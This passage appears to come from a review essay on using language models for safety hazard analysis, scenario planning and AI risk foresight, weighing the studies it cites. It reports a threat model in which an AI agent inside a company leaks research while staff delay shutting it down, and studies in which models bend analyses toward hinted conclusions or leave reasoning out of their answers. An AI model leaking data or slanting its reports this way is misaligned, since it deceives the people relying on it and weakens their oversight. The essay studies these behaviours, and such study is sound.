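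Early results were poor. Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite one study in which fewer than half of a model's STPA entries were correct and another in which about half were. They tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on an aircraft braking system from the *STPA Handbook*. They gave it the losses, hazards and control diagram, so people had already done the first two steps. GPT-4o wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the actions (78%) and 49 of the scenarios (98%) as both correct and useful.

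The second figure is hard to believe. The list of hazards in the prompt included some from other systems in the handbook, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data. GPT-4o linked 22 of its 50 loss scenarios to these hazards, and the raters marked all 22 as correct and useful. Without them, 27 useful scenarios remain. A loss scenario doesn't have to involve an unsafe control action, as the researchers reply, but it should involve the system under analysis. GPT-4o seems to have worked down the list, since its first five scenarios cover the first five hazards in order, one each, and none mentions the brakes.

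The comparison with a human-made analysis covered a simpler task. For 75 pairs of hazards and losses from the handbook's examples, GPT-4o had to decide whether the hazard could lead to the loss. It found every link the handbook lists but also added others, and for a radiation therapy system only half of its links matched the handbook's. At least one of the added links looks right, because it connects exposing a bystander to radiation with injuring a bystander, which the handbook does not. This suggests that a model can catch gaps in an expert's cross-references. But the researchers did not measure how many of the handbook's unsafe control actions GPT-4o found, and the model may have seen the handbook in training.

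In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a six-part version of the checklist to a system built around machine learning and found that language models explored problems effectively by following it. Both teams' results show that a model can carry out parts of STPA, but neither team asked the same model to list hazards without it, so the results don't show whether the method improves the model's analysis.

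*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that leaves less to the model. The model names the controllers and their commands, and ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Even so, the same method produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system with GPT-4o and 183 with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. This is probably partly because the software can create slots only for commands the model has named. If the model leaves the porter out of the library's control structure, it can fill every slot and the porter will still be missing from the analysis. Nobody has compared the two models' lists with an expert's, so the longer one is not necessarily better.

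Tetteh and colleagues also note that engineers use STPA on aircraft and medical pumps but not on the tool that performs the analysis. They therefore applied it to their own tool, treating the model, the automatic checks and the responsible engineer as controllers. The hazards they found include a report issued with unresolved errors and a system description altered to mislead the analysis. They used these hazards to derive eight rules for running the tool, such as keeping a record of every request, and 21 rules for its output, which must, for example, cover all four types of unsafe action and contain no invented safety standards.

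On 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, the average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.03 without any rules, 1.05 with general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the 21 specific rules. This is good evidence that detailed instructions change what a model writes, but weaker evidence that they improve its analysis. The same team wrote the rules and the scoring guide, so a model that follows the rules will naturally score well.

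The rules may also exclude useful findings. When the tool analysed its own design, the full set of rules cut the average number of unsafe control actions it listed from 143 to 97, and the results varied much less from run to run. The researchers think the rules focused the analysis, but no expert has checked whether the lost entries were worth keeping.

### Causes that a threat model of AI might miss

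In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) suggests that companies developing the most advanced AI could strengthen their safety work by adding STPA to their existing techniques. These companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic procedure for finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to an existing threat model in which an AI agent working inside a company leaks sensitive research, and calls for research on the method's costs and benefits to help companies decide whether to adopt it.

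Most of what the analysis added concerns people and organisations. Staff might detect a problem but delay shutting the system down because a commercial deadline is near or the security team lacks the authority to overrule the research team. A reviewer might be open to persuasion. A safeguard might fail unnoticed because there is no feedback on whether it worked. Such causes matter for catastrophic risks because a threat model that covers only an AI system's capabilities omits the possibility that people will fail to shut it down.

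STPA plausibly draws attention to these causes because its diagram includes managers and reviewers as well as software. But Mylius compared the result with an outline that was never meant to be exhaustive, and no second analyst spent the same time on the problem without STPA. The analysis also took its list of hazards from the existing threat model, so it shows how a known danger could arise but might not reveal a new one.

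Mylius also expects language models to take on more of this work, because STPA breaks an open-ended problem into small tasks whose results people can trace and check. The tests of automated STPA only partly support this. Models complete the small tasks readily, but a person still has to catch irrelevant scenarios, such as one about a satellite in an analysis of brakes.

### When two stories are the same scenario

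A model that fills in hundreds of cells will also repeat itself, so analysts need a rule for what counts as a different scenario. Abdelwahed and colleagues offer a precise one. Their program, Polyscene, is a logic solver and not a language model. The analyst describes the actors, what each of them wants and the events that can happen, and then picks a few "drivers", the uncertain factors that distinguish one future from another. Two chains of events count as different scenarios only if at least one driver ends differently. If out(π) stands for the final values of the drivers after a chain of events π, a set of scenarios Ψ passes the test when

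|{out(π) : π ∈ Ψ}| = |Ψ|.

In this version of Shell's exercise, the drivers are whether the oil producers stay united and whether the Middle East is at war. Whether war breaks out before or after the producers split, the scenario is the same, because both sequences end with war and divided producers. A war followed by an embargo from united producers is a different scenario.

Polyscene also turns the planners' other standards into rules that a program can check. A consistent chain, for instance, can't have an embargo that continues after the producers have split. In a plausible chain, every move must serve the actor's aims, respond to another actor or prepare for a later move.

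Abdelwahed and colleagues tried the program on relations between six countries as of 1 January 2021. With a limit of five events per chain, it produced eight scenarios, in which five of the 15 pairs of countries went to war. Three of those pairs fought within five years: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. But anyone who followed the news in 2021 could have done better than chance, and the researchers designed the test after the wars had happened. In a second case study, on shipping, the program's scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

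The rule suits an organisation that has to prepare for outcomes better than it suits a security team. If false accounts appear on the library's website, the outcome is the same whether an outsider stole a password or a librarian abused their powers, but the two cases need different defences. A security team could make the route one of the drivers, but it would then face the earlier problem of deciding which routes are really different.

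### A full matrix and an unchanged conclusion

Polyscene's results have to follow from the rules it is given, but a language model can fill in every cell of an ACH matrix and still give the answer it would have given without the matrix. The finished matrix will then look like the reason for that answer.

*Improving Language Models with Intentional Analysis* (2025) describes models that rushed to a conclusion on general-knowledge questions and then wrote an explanation to fit it. Asking for analysis first improved the results on those questions, but a model can also leave much of its analysis out of its answer. Zhong and colleagues read the records of their experiment and found several cases in which a model had used the structured techniques to work out many plausible explanations, then omitted most of them from its final list.

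*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tests whether hints about the desired result change a model's analysis. Allen and Peterson created artificial data on hospital mergers and prices, so they knew the correct conclusion. They had 14 models analyse it, changing only the hints about which result was wanted. Many of the models were swayed by hints that a reliable analyst would ignore, and those most likely to be right without a hint were often the most easily swayed. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model recognises more defensible ways to analyse the data, and so has more ways to reach the answer someone seems to want.

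That task was statistical and did not involve ACH. But a matrix could well make the problem worse, because a hint can affect each of its ratings. The library's matrix of false accounts has 15 ratings, and changing one by a single point produced a tie.

Similar tests would show whether a model's conclusion depends on its matrix:

| What the tester changes | What a reliable model should do |
|---|---|
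| Reverses a decisive piece of evidence | Change the affected ratings and, if necessary, the conclusion |
| Hints at the answer the reader wants | Change nothing |
| Swaps the ratings of two hypotheses | Draw the conclusion that the new ratings support, or object to them |
| Removes the evidence but leaves the empty matrix | Decline to fill it in |

In the library case, a tester could replace "nobody has used the accounts" with "someone used the accounts from outside the college on the same night". If the model still gives a software fault as the cause, its conclusion probably didn't come from the evidence. Each test needs a change that should alter the answer, and it needs several runs because a model's answers vary.

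Software can also force the conclusion to follow from the ratings, as the formula in *Evidence Matrix Reasoning* does. The ratings themselves can still be biased, although asking about one article and one indicator at a time should make it harder to steer them all towards one answer. The most elaborate version of that system offers less protection against bias, because a separate model chooses the final answer and can overrule the formula.

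### Machine analysis and Directive 203

Intelligence agencies have another reason to care about these tests, because their analysis must meet the standards in Directive 203. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* is a research question, submitted by a US Air Force intelligence unit, about how anyone could verify that a language model's work is objective, politically independent and traceable to its sources. It offers no measurements, and the studies described here scored models on other criteria.

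Traceability is probably the easiest of the three to check, because a reviewer can look up each source and see whether it supports the claim. *GroundWork* (2026) describes a program that helps with this by letting an analyst write two competing judgements and test both against a set of documents. Its developers evaluated it through worked examples and expert feedback, which can show that analysts find it useful but not how often the model misreads a source.

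Objectivity and political independence are harder to judge from a finished report, since a model can easily produce a balanced tone, a list of alternatives and the approved words for probability. Allen and Peterson's method would test them more directly. An agency could give a model the same intelligence several times, vary only what the prompt implies about the government's preferred conclusion, and count how often its judgement changes.

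## How do experts rate machine-generated risks beside human ones?

In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had experts and a language model apply the same method to the same four AI products, which makes the comparison fairer, and then had nearly 300 other people rate the results. They conclude that models should supply breadth and experts judgement, but their detailed results support only part of this. Raters more often called the model's risks systemic, meaning large enough to affect whole societies or markets, but they did not find those risks more novel than the human ones and found them harder to understand.

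### Three rounds of consequences

The Futures Wheel is a brainstorming method that starts from one change and works outwards. Participants put the change in the centre, surround it with its immediate consequences, and then ask what each of those would lead to. One of the four products was a "griefbot", an avatar that imitates a dead relative by drawing on old messages and other records. A chain from its wheel runs roughly as follows:

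1. Families talk to the avatar every day, and lawmakers begin to regulate how anyone may represent the dead.
2. Relatives quarrel over the avatar and sue over its misuse.
3. The lawsuits overload the courts, and society becomes more divided.

The researchers automated the method with six agents. Each was a copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, with one of six attitudes to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". In a trial without these attitudes, more than 90% of the final consequences were negative. The agents worked separately, building only on their own earlier answers. In one wheel for a chatbot companion, the six agents listed 19 immediate consequences, 60 in the second round and 100 in the third. Each agent then sorted its third-round consequences into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates.

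Two instructions in the prompts affect how the results should be interpreted. The prompts told the agents to write every consequence as a present certainty, although each extra step makes a chain of consequences less probable. The third-round prompt also asked for systemic consequences, which it defined in terms adapted from the EU's Code of Practice.

### The people and the raters

Fröhling and colleagues chose products at different stages of development. Chatbot companions were already in wide use. Companies were selling early versions of a soft toy that answers children's questions about science. Griefbots were in small trials, and the "death app", which would match people seeking assisted dying with providers, was only a concept.

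The researchers recruited 84 people online to complete a wheel individually. Twenty-four experts and 24 laypeople worked without AI, with six of each on every product. The experts had relevant jobs, such as psychologists for the griefbot and doctors and nurses for the death app, but they were not specialists in foresight or AI risk. Another 18 experts and 18 laypeople worked on three of the products with AI help, which consisted of a chat window and a button that generated consequences.

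A panel of 170 experts rated the risks written by agents, and a separate panel of 120 rated those written by people. The panels included developers, designers, lawyers, healthcare workers and people who make decisions about AI systems. They did not know whether a person or a model had written a risk. They scored each risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, voted on whether it was systemic, and rated their agreement with ten statements about its specificity, novelty, ease of use and value for policy.

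Finally, the researchers interviewed seven people they called "domain leaders" about the toy, the griefbot and the death app. Four of the seven were doctoral students, but all had worked on relevant subjects.

### Scores that are mostly close

The expert panels gave these average scores to risks generated by the agents and by people without AI help. The human averages cover risks from both experts and laypeople, so experts alone would probably have done better.

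| Rating (agents / people) | Toy | Griefbot | Death app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes that the risk is systemic | 86% / 68% | 78% / 52% | 78% / 63% |
| Severity | 3.69 / 3.44 | 3.68 / 3.40 | 3.78 / 3.54 |
| Likelihood | 3.79 / 3.71 | 3.71 / 3.12 | 3.79 / 3.81 |
| Plausibility | 3.81 / 4.06 | 3.86 / 3.57 | 3.73 / 4.04 |
| Novelty | 2.88 / 3.11 | 2.95 / 2.78 | 2.88 / 2.98 |
| Usefulness for policy | 3.73 / 3.85 | 4.03 / 3.16 | 3.96 / 3.80 |
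| Need to learn a lot first | 3.60 / 2.54 | 3.63 / 2.75 | 3.65 / 2.95 |

Fröhling and colleagues write in their main text that raters gave the human risks low novelty scores but judged them more likely and more severe. The table, taken from the article's appendix, contradicts this. The agents' risks scored higher on severity for all three products, though only by about a quarter of a point. They scored clearly higher on likelihood for the griefbot and about the same as the human risks for the other two. Novelty did not differ significantly for any product, and the agents' averages of just under 3 mean that raters were close to neutral on whether they had heard of a risk before. The appendix leaves out the chatbot, but one product is unlikely to reverse the overall pattern.

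The agents did best on the griefbot, where raters found their risks much more useful for policy than those written by people. Human risks were rated more plausible for the toy and the death app. Their clearest advantage was that readers needed to learn less before they could engage with them.

Workers gave the scenarios in La Malfa and colleagues' study a plausibility score of 4.03. The human-written risks in Fröhling and colleagues' study provide a rough baseline, averaging between 3.57 and 4.06 on a similar scale. The two studies used different raters and subjects, but ordinary participants seem able to write risks that score as high as 4.03.

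The likelihood scores are somewhat suspect. The agents' averages are close to 4 ("likely"), yet the griefbot list includes "Legal and moral frameworks governing personal identity collapse". Some entries may have scored lower, but it is hard to believe that the raters expected most of the listed outcomes to happen. They may have been rating plausibility instead.

### How large is the systemic gap?

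Fröhling and colleagues report a much wider gap on systemic risks than the table shows. By their count, the expert panel judged 93% of the agents' risks systemic. For people without AI help, the share was 12% to 43% in most groups.

These percentages seem to count a risk as systemic when most of its raters voted yes, and a majority rule can turn a small difference into a large one. For example, if 55% of raters vote yes on every risk in a list, the whole list counts as systemic, but if 45% do, none of it does. The shares of individual yes votes, 78–86% for the agents' risks and 52–68% for people's, better show how far apart the lists were.

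The death app was an exception, as all seven of the risks that the article counts for unaided experts qualified as systemic. Doctors and nurses may find it easier to think about institutions when a product would directly involve hospitals, courts and legislatures. Seven risks are too few to establish this, but they suggest that experts can identify systemic risks without a model.

Part of the remaining gap may come from wording. One layperson wrote "Loneliness / vicious cycle" about the griefbot, while an agent wrote "Social isolation and entrenched loneliness increase among large segments of society". The worry is much the same, but only the agent mentioned society, as its prompt required. The people used an interface that mirrored the agents' three rounds, but a language model follows a template more closely than someone typing short notes into an online form. An editor could rewrite both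 lists in one style before anyone rated them, which would show how much of the gap comes from the ideas.

Using two panels adds some uncertainty, because people often judge an item against the others they have just seen. One panel saw only sweeping statements, while the other saw mostly personal ones. A single panel rating a mixed list would have avoided this problem. However, the researchers screened both panels in the same way, removing anyone who did not recognise a sample risk as systemic. This may have made the remaining raters more likely to vote yes, but it should have affected both sets.

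### More entries, or more risks?

The agents also listed more risks, averaging 27 distinct risks per run for the toy and 47 for the griefbot, compared with 10 and 17 from unaided experts. The study ran the agents 30 times, mainly to test whether their output was stable. The agents' lists that went to the raters held 25 to 32 risks per product, roughly what a single run produces. Each of those lists came from a pipeline of six agents, and each list from unaided experts pooled the work of six people.

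Matching numbers of risks don't imply equal effort, because only the experts get tired. An expert who writes three risks in an online study could probably write more in a day-long workshop, so the totals don't measure how much the experts knew.

The article's counts are also inconsistent. The text gives a range of 7 to 17 risks for the unaided experts, but a breakdown by subject shows 30 for the chatbot companion, more than the 25 on the agents' list. For the death app, the breakdown shows 7 risks from the experts, while a separate list shows 11.

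Duplicates inflate the agents' totals. The program merged two entries only if they meant exactly the same thing, so the toy's list has separate entries for "Critical thinking skills decline systemically among youth", "Critical analytical skills are systematically underdeveloped" and "Skill development deficiencies in critical reasoning become pervasive". Most analysts would probably merge all three. In one run the researchers examined closely, removing duplicates cut the list only from 27 to 25.

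A better measure of breadth is how evenly the risks spread over different subjects. Fröhling and colleagues had a model assign each risk to one of six categories: political, economic, social, technological, environmental or legal. They then calculated

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln 6,

where pₖ is the share of risks in category k. H is 0 if every risk falls into one category and 1 if the risks are spread evenly over all six. The agents scored between 0.42 and 0.76, and the unaided experts between 0.20 and 0.53. The agents' list was more varied than the experts' for every product, which is the best evidence in the study that the model added breadth. The laypeople's list was more varied than the agents' for the toy.

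Running the program again produced new risks at first, but the number of distinct ones began to level off after about 20 runs, as this model, with these prompts, mostly repeated itself. The list can still have gaps. Environmental consequences, for example, were almost entirely absent from the output of all three models the researchers tried, including the larger GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote about 50% more consequences per run than GPT-4.1 mini, but the researchers chose the smaller model because it was about four times faster and 75 times cheaper. No expert panel rated a list from GPT-5, so the scores describe a cheap model from 2025 and probably understate what the best current models can do.

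### What the leaders rejected and added

The domain leaders were stricter than the expert panel, judging about 75% of the risks the agents generated to be systemic. Their ratings also varied. Of the three who reviewed the griefbot, one judged 53% of its risks systemic, and the other two judged 72% and 78% systemic.

The leaders found some risks too personal. One dismissed a decline in children's social skills, arguing that "life will find a way". Another doubted that family conflicts over assisted dying were systemic without evidence of wider disruption. Leaders also rejected entries that did not look like risks. One could not see how an expansion of international health services, which an agent had listed, was a negative. The researchers had also asked the leaders to set aside unclear or badly worded entries.

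Some entries were hard to judge, perhaps because they didn't explain how the risk would arise. For example, "Cybersecurity threats multiply rapidly" appears under the chatbot companion with no indication of how a chatbot would cause it. The agent had worked through two earlier steps to reach each risk, but the cards showed raters only the risk and its impact. A threat scenario needs those steps because a defender has to know where to intervene. Including them on the cards would take no extra work and might reduce how much readers need to learn first.

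The leaders then added 19 risks of their own. For example, a child might tell only the toy about abuse, so no school or police officer hears of it. Discarded toys would add to electronic waste. Criminals could use data about a person's grief for blackmail. Local governments could use the death app to pressure vulnerable people.

These additions are more specific than most of the agents' risks, and several name someone who acts. But not all are new. The agents' list for the death app already included "Vulnerable populations face systemic coercion pressures", and the leader's version mainly identifies who might apply the pressure. The leaders had also just read the agents' list, and some said it spared them from starting with a blank page. Their 19 additions therefore show what experts can add to a model's list, but not what the same experts would have written without it or whether more runs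 would have filled some of the gaps.

### What AI help changed

The human-plus-AI condition comes closest to how an organisation might use such a tool. On the three products tested both ways, experts listed 7 to 17 risks per product alone and 23 to 32 with AI help. The increase is not surprising, because participants could press a button that wrote consequences for them. The totals also don't separate participants' own ideas from the AI suggestions they accepted.

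Quality did not rise with quantity. These averages again combine experts and laypeople:

| Rating (alone / with AI help) | Toy | Griefbot | Death app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes that the risk is systemic | 68% / 54% | 52% / 66% | 63% / 63% |
| Plausibility | 4.06 / 3.81 | 3.57 / 3.90 | 4.04 / 3.59 |
| Specific to this product | 3.54 / 3.02 | 2.91 / 3.01 | 3.54 / 2.64 |
| Usefulness for policy | 3.85 / 3.65 | 3.16 / 3.80 | 3.80 / 3.69 |

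Only the griefbot risks improved on every measure. For the other two products, the risks in the longer lists were less plausible and less specific on average. A longer list can contain more good risks than a shorter one even if its average is lower. But someone has to pick them out, and the study did not measure how long that takes or whether the suggestions anchored people's thinking.

Fröhling and colleagues recommend that agents produce a broad list and experts filter it and add context. The proposal is sensible, and the leaders' interviews offer some support for it. The ratings from the human-plus-AI condition are less encouraging, although its participants were recruited online and wrote and accepted ideas in one sitting, with no separate filtering stage. Nobody has yet compared the results of the recommended process with those of a similar team working without a model.

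### A more experienced panel

Foresight professionals at first doubted machine-written scenarios. *Three ways ChatGPT could support strategic foresight* (2023), from the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, said ChatGPT's scenarios were close to the futures people already expected because the model drew on data about how the world had worked in the past. Many professionals have since adopted the tools anyway. UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* cites a World Economic Forum and OECD report based on 167 foresight experts in mid-2025, in which 63% said they used AI to develop scenarios, though that figure doesn't measure the scenarios' quality.

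An early test used a panel with much more experience than Fröhling and colleagues' participants. Its 20 futurists, architects, office planners, science fiction writers and other specialists had worked in their fields for an average of 19.3 years. In a 2021 Delphi study on the office of the future, they rated and revised 23 short scenarios, such as one in which employees hold meetings in self-driving cars. In 2023, Mueller, Thoring and colleagues gave the same scenarios to GPT-4 and told it to answer as each kind of expert in turn (*Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI*).

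The human experts and GPT-4's simulated experts both rated how likely each scenario was, from −2 to +2. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of 0.64 and fell on the same side of zero for 18 of the 23 scenarios. But the simulated experts agreed with one another far more than the real ones did, with an average standard deviation per scenario of 0.47, compared with 1.13 for the people. The simulated panel's averages were also about twice as far from zero. These two results are connected, because when experts disagree, their high and low ratings cancel out and the average moves towards zero. The simulated panel's greater confidence may therefore only reflect its lack of variety.

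GPT-4 also chose "very unlikely" only once in 420 ratings, while the human experts chose it 41 times. When the prompt included more detail about the study, the correlation fell to 0.45. When Mueller and colleagues gave GPT-4 the experts' names and careers and asked it to imitate them individually, the correlation between each expert's ratings and the imitation's was only 0.11.

The difference in written comments matters more for improving scenarios. GPT-4 justified every rating, in 35 words on average. The experts commented only about a quarter of the time and more briefly, but they asked questions, suggested sources and sometimes challenged a scenario's assumptions. One expert objected to a scenario in which an office gives up digital media, arguing that people will always use the latest technology. GPT-4 called the same idea "interesting" and mentioned possible problems with efficiency.

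Mueller and colleagues also had GPT-4 write three variations on each of ten scenarios. Two researchers rated the 30 variations for innovativeness, with an average score of 0.3 on the scale from −2 to +2. Both rated eight variations as at least "innovative", and two as "very innovative". This resembles the near-neutral novelty scores for Fröhling and colleagues' agents, with a few good ideas among many obvious ones. But the study did not ask the human experts to write variations for comparison, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

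Neither study concerned deliberate attacks. In security, the bank experts who reviewed Auspex for Crossman and colleagues did not rate human-written scenarios under the same conditions. Such a test could use the bank's existing hand-made threat models. An editor would put these and Auspex's output into one format, and experts who had worked on neither would rate them.

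## Do more machine-generated scenarios cover more possibilities?

A longer list of scenarios usually covers more possibilities, but often far fewer than its length suggests, because language models keep producing the same few types. The agents that filled in Fröhling and colleagues' Futures Wheels produced few new risks after about 20 runs. La Malfa and colleagues sorted their 8,356 workplace scenarios into just 44 sub-categories, an average of about 190 scenarios per sub-category.

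### Counting types as well as scenarios

Writing a scenario is a little like drawing a ball from a bag in which some colours are more common than others. If a scenario has probability pᵢ of being of type i, and the draws are independent, the chance that type i is still missing after N draws is (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ. The expected number of distinct types is therefore

D(N) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ].

Suppose the college library's website faces ten types of threat. One model is equally likely to write about each type. Another writes 90% of its scenarios about two types and divides the rest equally among the other eight.

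| | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of each type per scenario | 0.10 for all ten | 0.45 for two, 0.0125 for eight |
| Expected types after 20 scenarios | 8.8 | 3.8 |
| Expected types after 100 scenarios | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| Expected types after 150 scenarios | 10.0 | 8.8 |

The uneven model needs about 150 scenarios to cover as much as the even model covers in 20. If a type has a probability of zero, generating more scenarios will never produce it.

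Nobody knows these probabilities in practice, but a team can use the list to estimate the chance of seeing a new type. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If f₁ types have appeared exactly once among n scenarios, the chance that the next scenario will be of a new type is roughly f₁/n. For example, if 100 scenarios for the library include four types that appear only once, the next scenario has about a 4% chance of adding a type. A team could use this estimate to decide when to stop generating scenarios, but a low value means only that this model is unlikely to add much more with this prompt, and the list could still be missing important threats.

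The estimate also depends on the rule for merging similar threats. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) warns that if near-paraphrases count as different threats, almost everything looks new and the estimate stays close to 1. If threats are grouped into broader types, the same output soon looks complete.

### A thousand product ideas

Some of the best evidence on how coverage grows comes from product design. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 ideas that American business students wrote in 2021 with 200 from a March 2023 version of GPT-4. The task was to invent a product for college students that could sell for $50 or less. For half of its ideas, GPT-4 also received six successful ideas from earlier classes.

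College-age people recruited online said how likely they would be to buy each product, without knowing who had thought of it. The average was 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for GPT-4's ideas when it was shown no examples, and 49% when it was shown some. GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. Ratings of the students' ideas barely changed when a model rewrote them in GPT-4's style, so better writing doesn't seem to explain GPT-4's higher ratings.

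But GPT-4's ideas were much more alike. The average cosine similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 to 0.43 for GPT-4, and most of the gap remained after a model rewrote all 400 ideas in one style. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed three earlier studies of AI creativity and found that the AI ideas were less diverse than the human ones in every comparison, though the size of the gap varied greatly.

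The researchers then tested whether generating more ideas could make up for this. For each student idea, they found the closest match in a growing pool of GPT-4o ideas. The average distance to the closest match (1 minus the cosine similarity) fell from 0.546 with 100 ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

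Terwiesch and colleagues describe this as approaching human-level coverage. That seems generous, because generating ten times as many ideas reduced the average distance by only about an eighth. A better benchmark would be how closely a second class of students matched the first. The measure also doesn't count good ideas that GPT-4o produced and the students missed.

Product ideas are an imperfect guide to threats. A company needs only one excellent product, while a security team needs its list to include whichever flaw an attacker uses. The student ideas least like GPT-4's also tended to be the ones people were least likely to buy, so a company would lose little by missing them, but an unusual attack can still succeed. Similar entries can also belong in a threat model, because two databases may have almost identical flaws that both need fixing.

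Software requirements are a closer comparison, because they also describe a particular system. In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025), models reproduced basic requirements well, but their output varied much less than students' work. The students scored 98.6% on the diversity measure, and Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored 44.2%. A machine-generated threat model could easily have the same pattern, with most of the standard entries and few unusual ones.

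### What 241 models answered about extinction

Using many different models might produce more variety. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a survey of AI researchers (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

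| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The comparison slightly exaggerates how much the models agree, because each model's figure is the average of five runs, while each researcher answered only once. But single answers from the models would still have varied far less than the researchers' answers. The models are also becoming more alike. The standard deviation was 5.5 points across models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points across those released on or after that date.

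Kauk also asked each model to choose the most likely main cause from four options. The models chose loss of control over AI, or "rogue AI", in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, organisational failures in 1%, and malicious use in 0% after rounding.

A threat model built by asking many systems for the most likely catastrophe would hardly include people who deliberately misuse AI. However, the models had to choose a single cause, and most could probably describe a case of malicious use if asked. The survey therefore shows how strongly their first choices agree, not how many causes they could list. The researchers' survey has no comparable figure for causes, so it is also unclear whether people would have been more evenly divided.

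### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. Models learn from much of the same text, including published estimates of this risk, and 18% of the explanations in Kauk's survey mentioned surveys, polls, experts or forecasters. Their agreement is therefore probably less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had reached the same estimate independently.

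Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors matter on a task with an answer key. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. If k models make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth about

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The correlation on the main test was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding models helps very little, since n can never exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. Even 241 models with this correlation would be worth fewer than three independent votes.

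All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect this on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 72% for the panel overall, so agreement carried some information, but independent voters who all agreed would have been right almost every time. Some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

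Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection of tests and 42% on another, where chance would have produced about 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that agreement between models is more useful when their wrong answers differ. If ten models make unrelated mistakes on a reasoning problem, the correct answer will probably be the most common one. But no measure of agreement can detect the cases in which every model makes the same mistake, and for existential risk we have no answer key to show how common those cases are.

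### Why models repeat themselves

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) distinguishes two causes of repetition. The first is that every session with a model starts from the same store of knowledge. A birdwatcher and a software engineer start from different knowledge, but training combines the writing of both into one model. The second cause is fixation, in which early ideas limit later ones. For example, a model that first suggests a fitness tracker may go on to suggest several more devices with sensors.

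In one study, researchers asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and asked GPT-4o for ten in each of 99 separate sessions. They labelled every idea by the health goal it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, which allowed 810 combinations. The people's ideas covered 208 of these combinations and GPT-4o's covered 89.

Within a single list of ten, however, GPT-4o explored new categories as quickly as a person did. The difference lay in the first idea on each list. First ideas from groups of ten people covered an average of 14.3 categories, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026. Ten identical ideas would have covered only three categories. A newer model can therefore be more repetitive, at least in its first idea.

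For threat modelling, this implies that one run of a model might be about as broad as one person's list, but 20 runs would be much narrower than 20 people's lists. It would also explain why diversity fell from 0.679 to 0.452 in a study by Terwiesch and colleagues when GPT-4o wrote each product idea in a fresh session with the same prompt. The model no longer had its earlier ideas in context, so it could not avoid repeating them.

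Some claims about repetition are overstated. Jiang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers formed just two main clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, but the rest included dozens of other comparisons. The river is also a very old human metaphor, and neither team had a reliable sample of human answers.

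Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that embedding software can give two answers to the same prompt a high similarity score even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas passed the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had used for convergence. Some excess similarity remained after correcting for this, so the models' answers are repetitive, but similarity scores can overstate the repetition. The pattern of one dominant answer and many rare ones is close to the uneven model in the library example, and it means that a better prompt might bring out more of the rare answers.

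### Personas and short titles

Deng and colleagues tested a remedy for each cause. To vary the starting point, they gave each session a different persona, either a well-known figure from the fitness business or an ordinary person such as a father who appreciates ballet. To reduce fixation, they had the model list ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then write full descriptions. These are the numbers of combinations covered by 99 sessions:

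| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Short titles first | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Well-known personas | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
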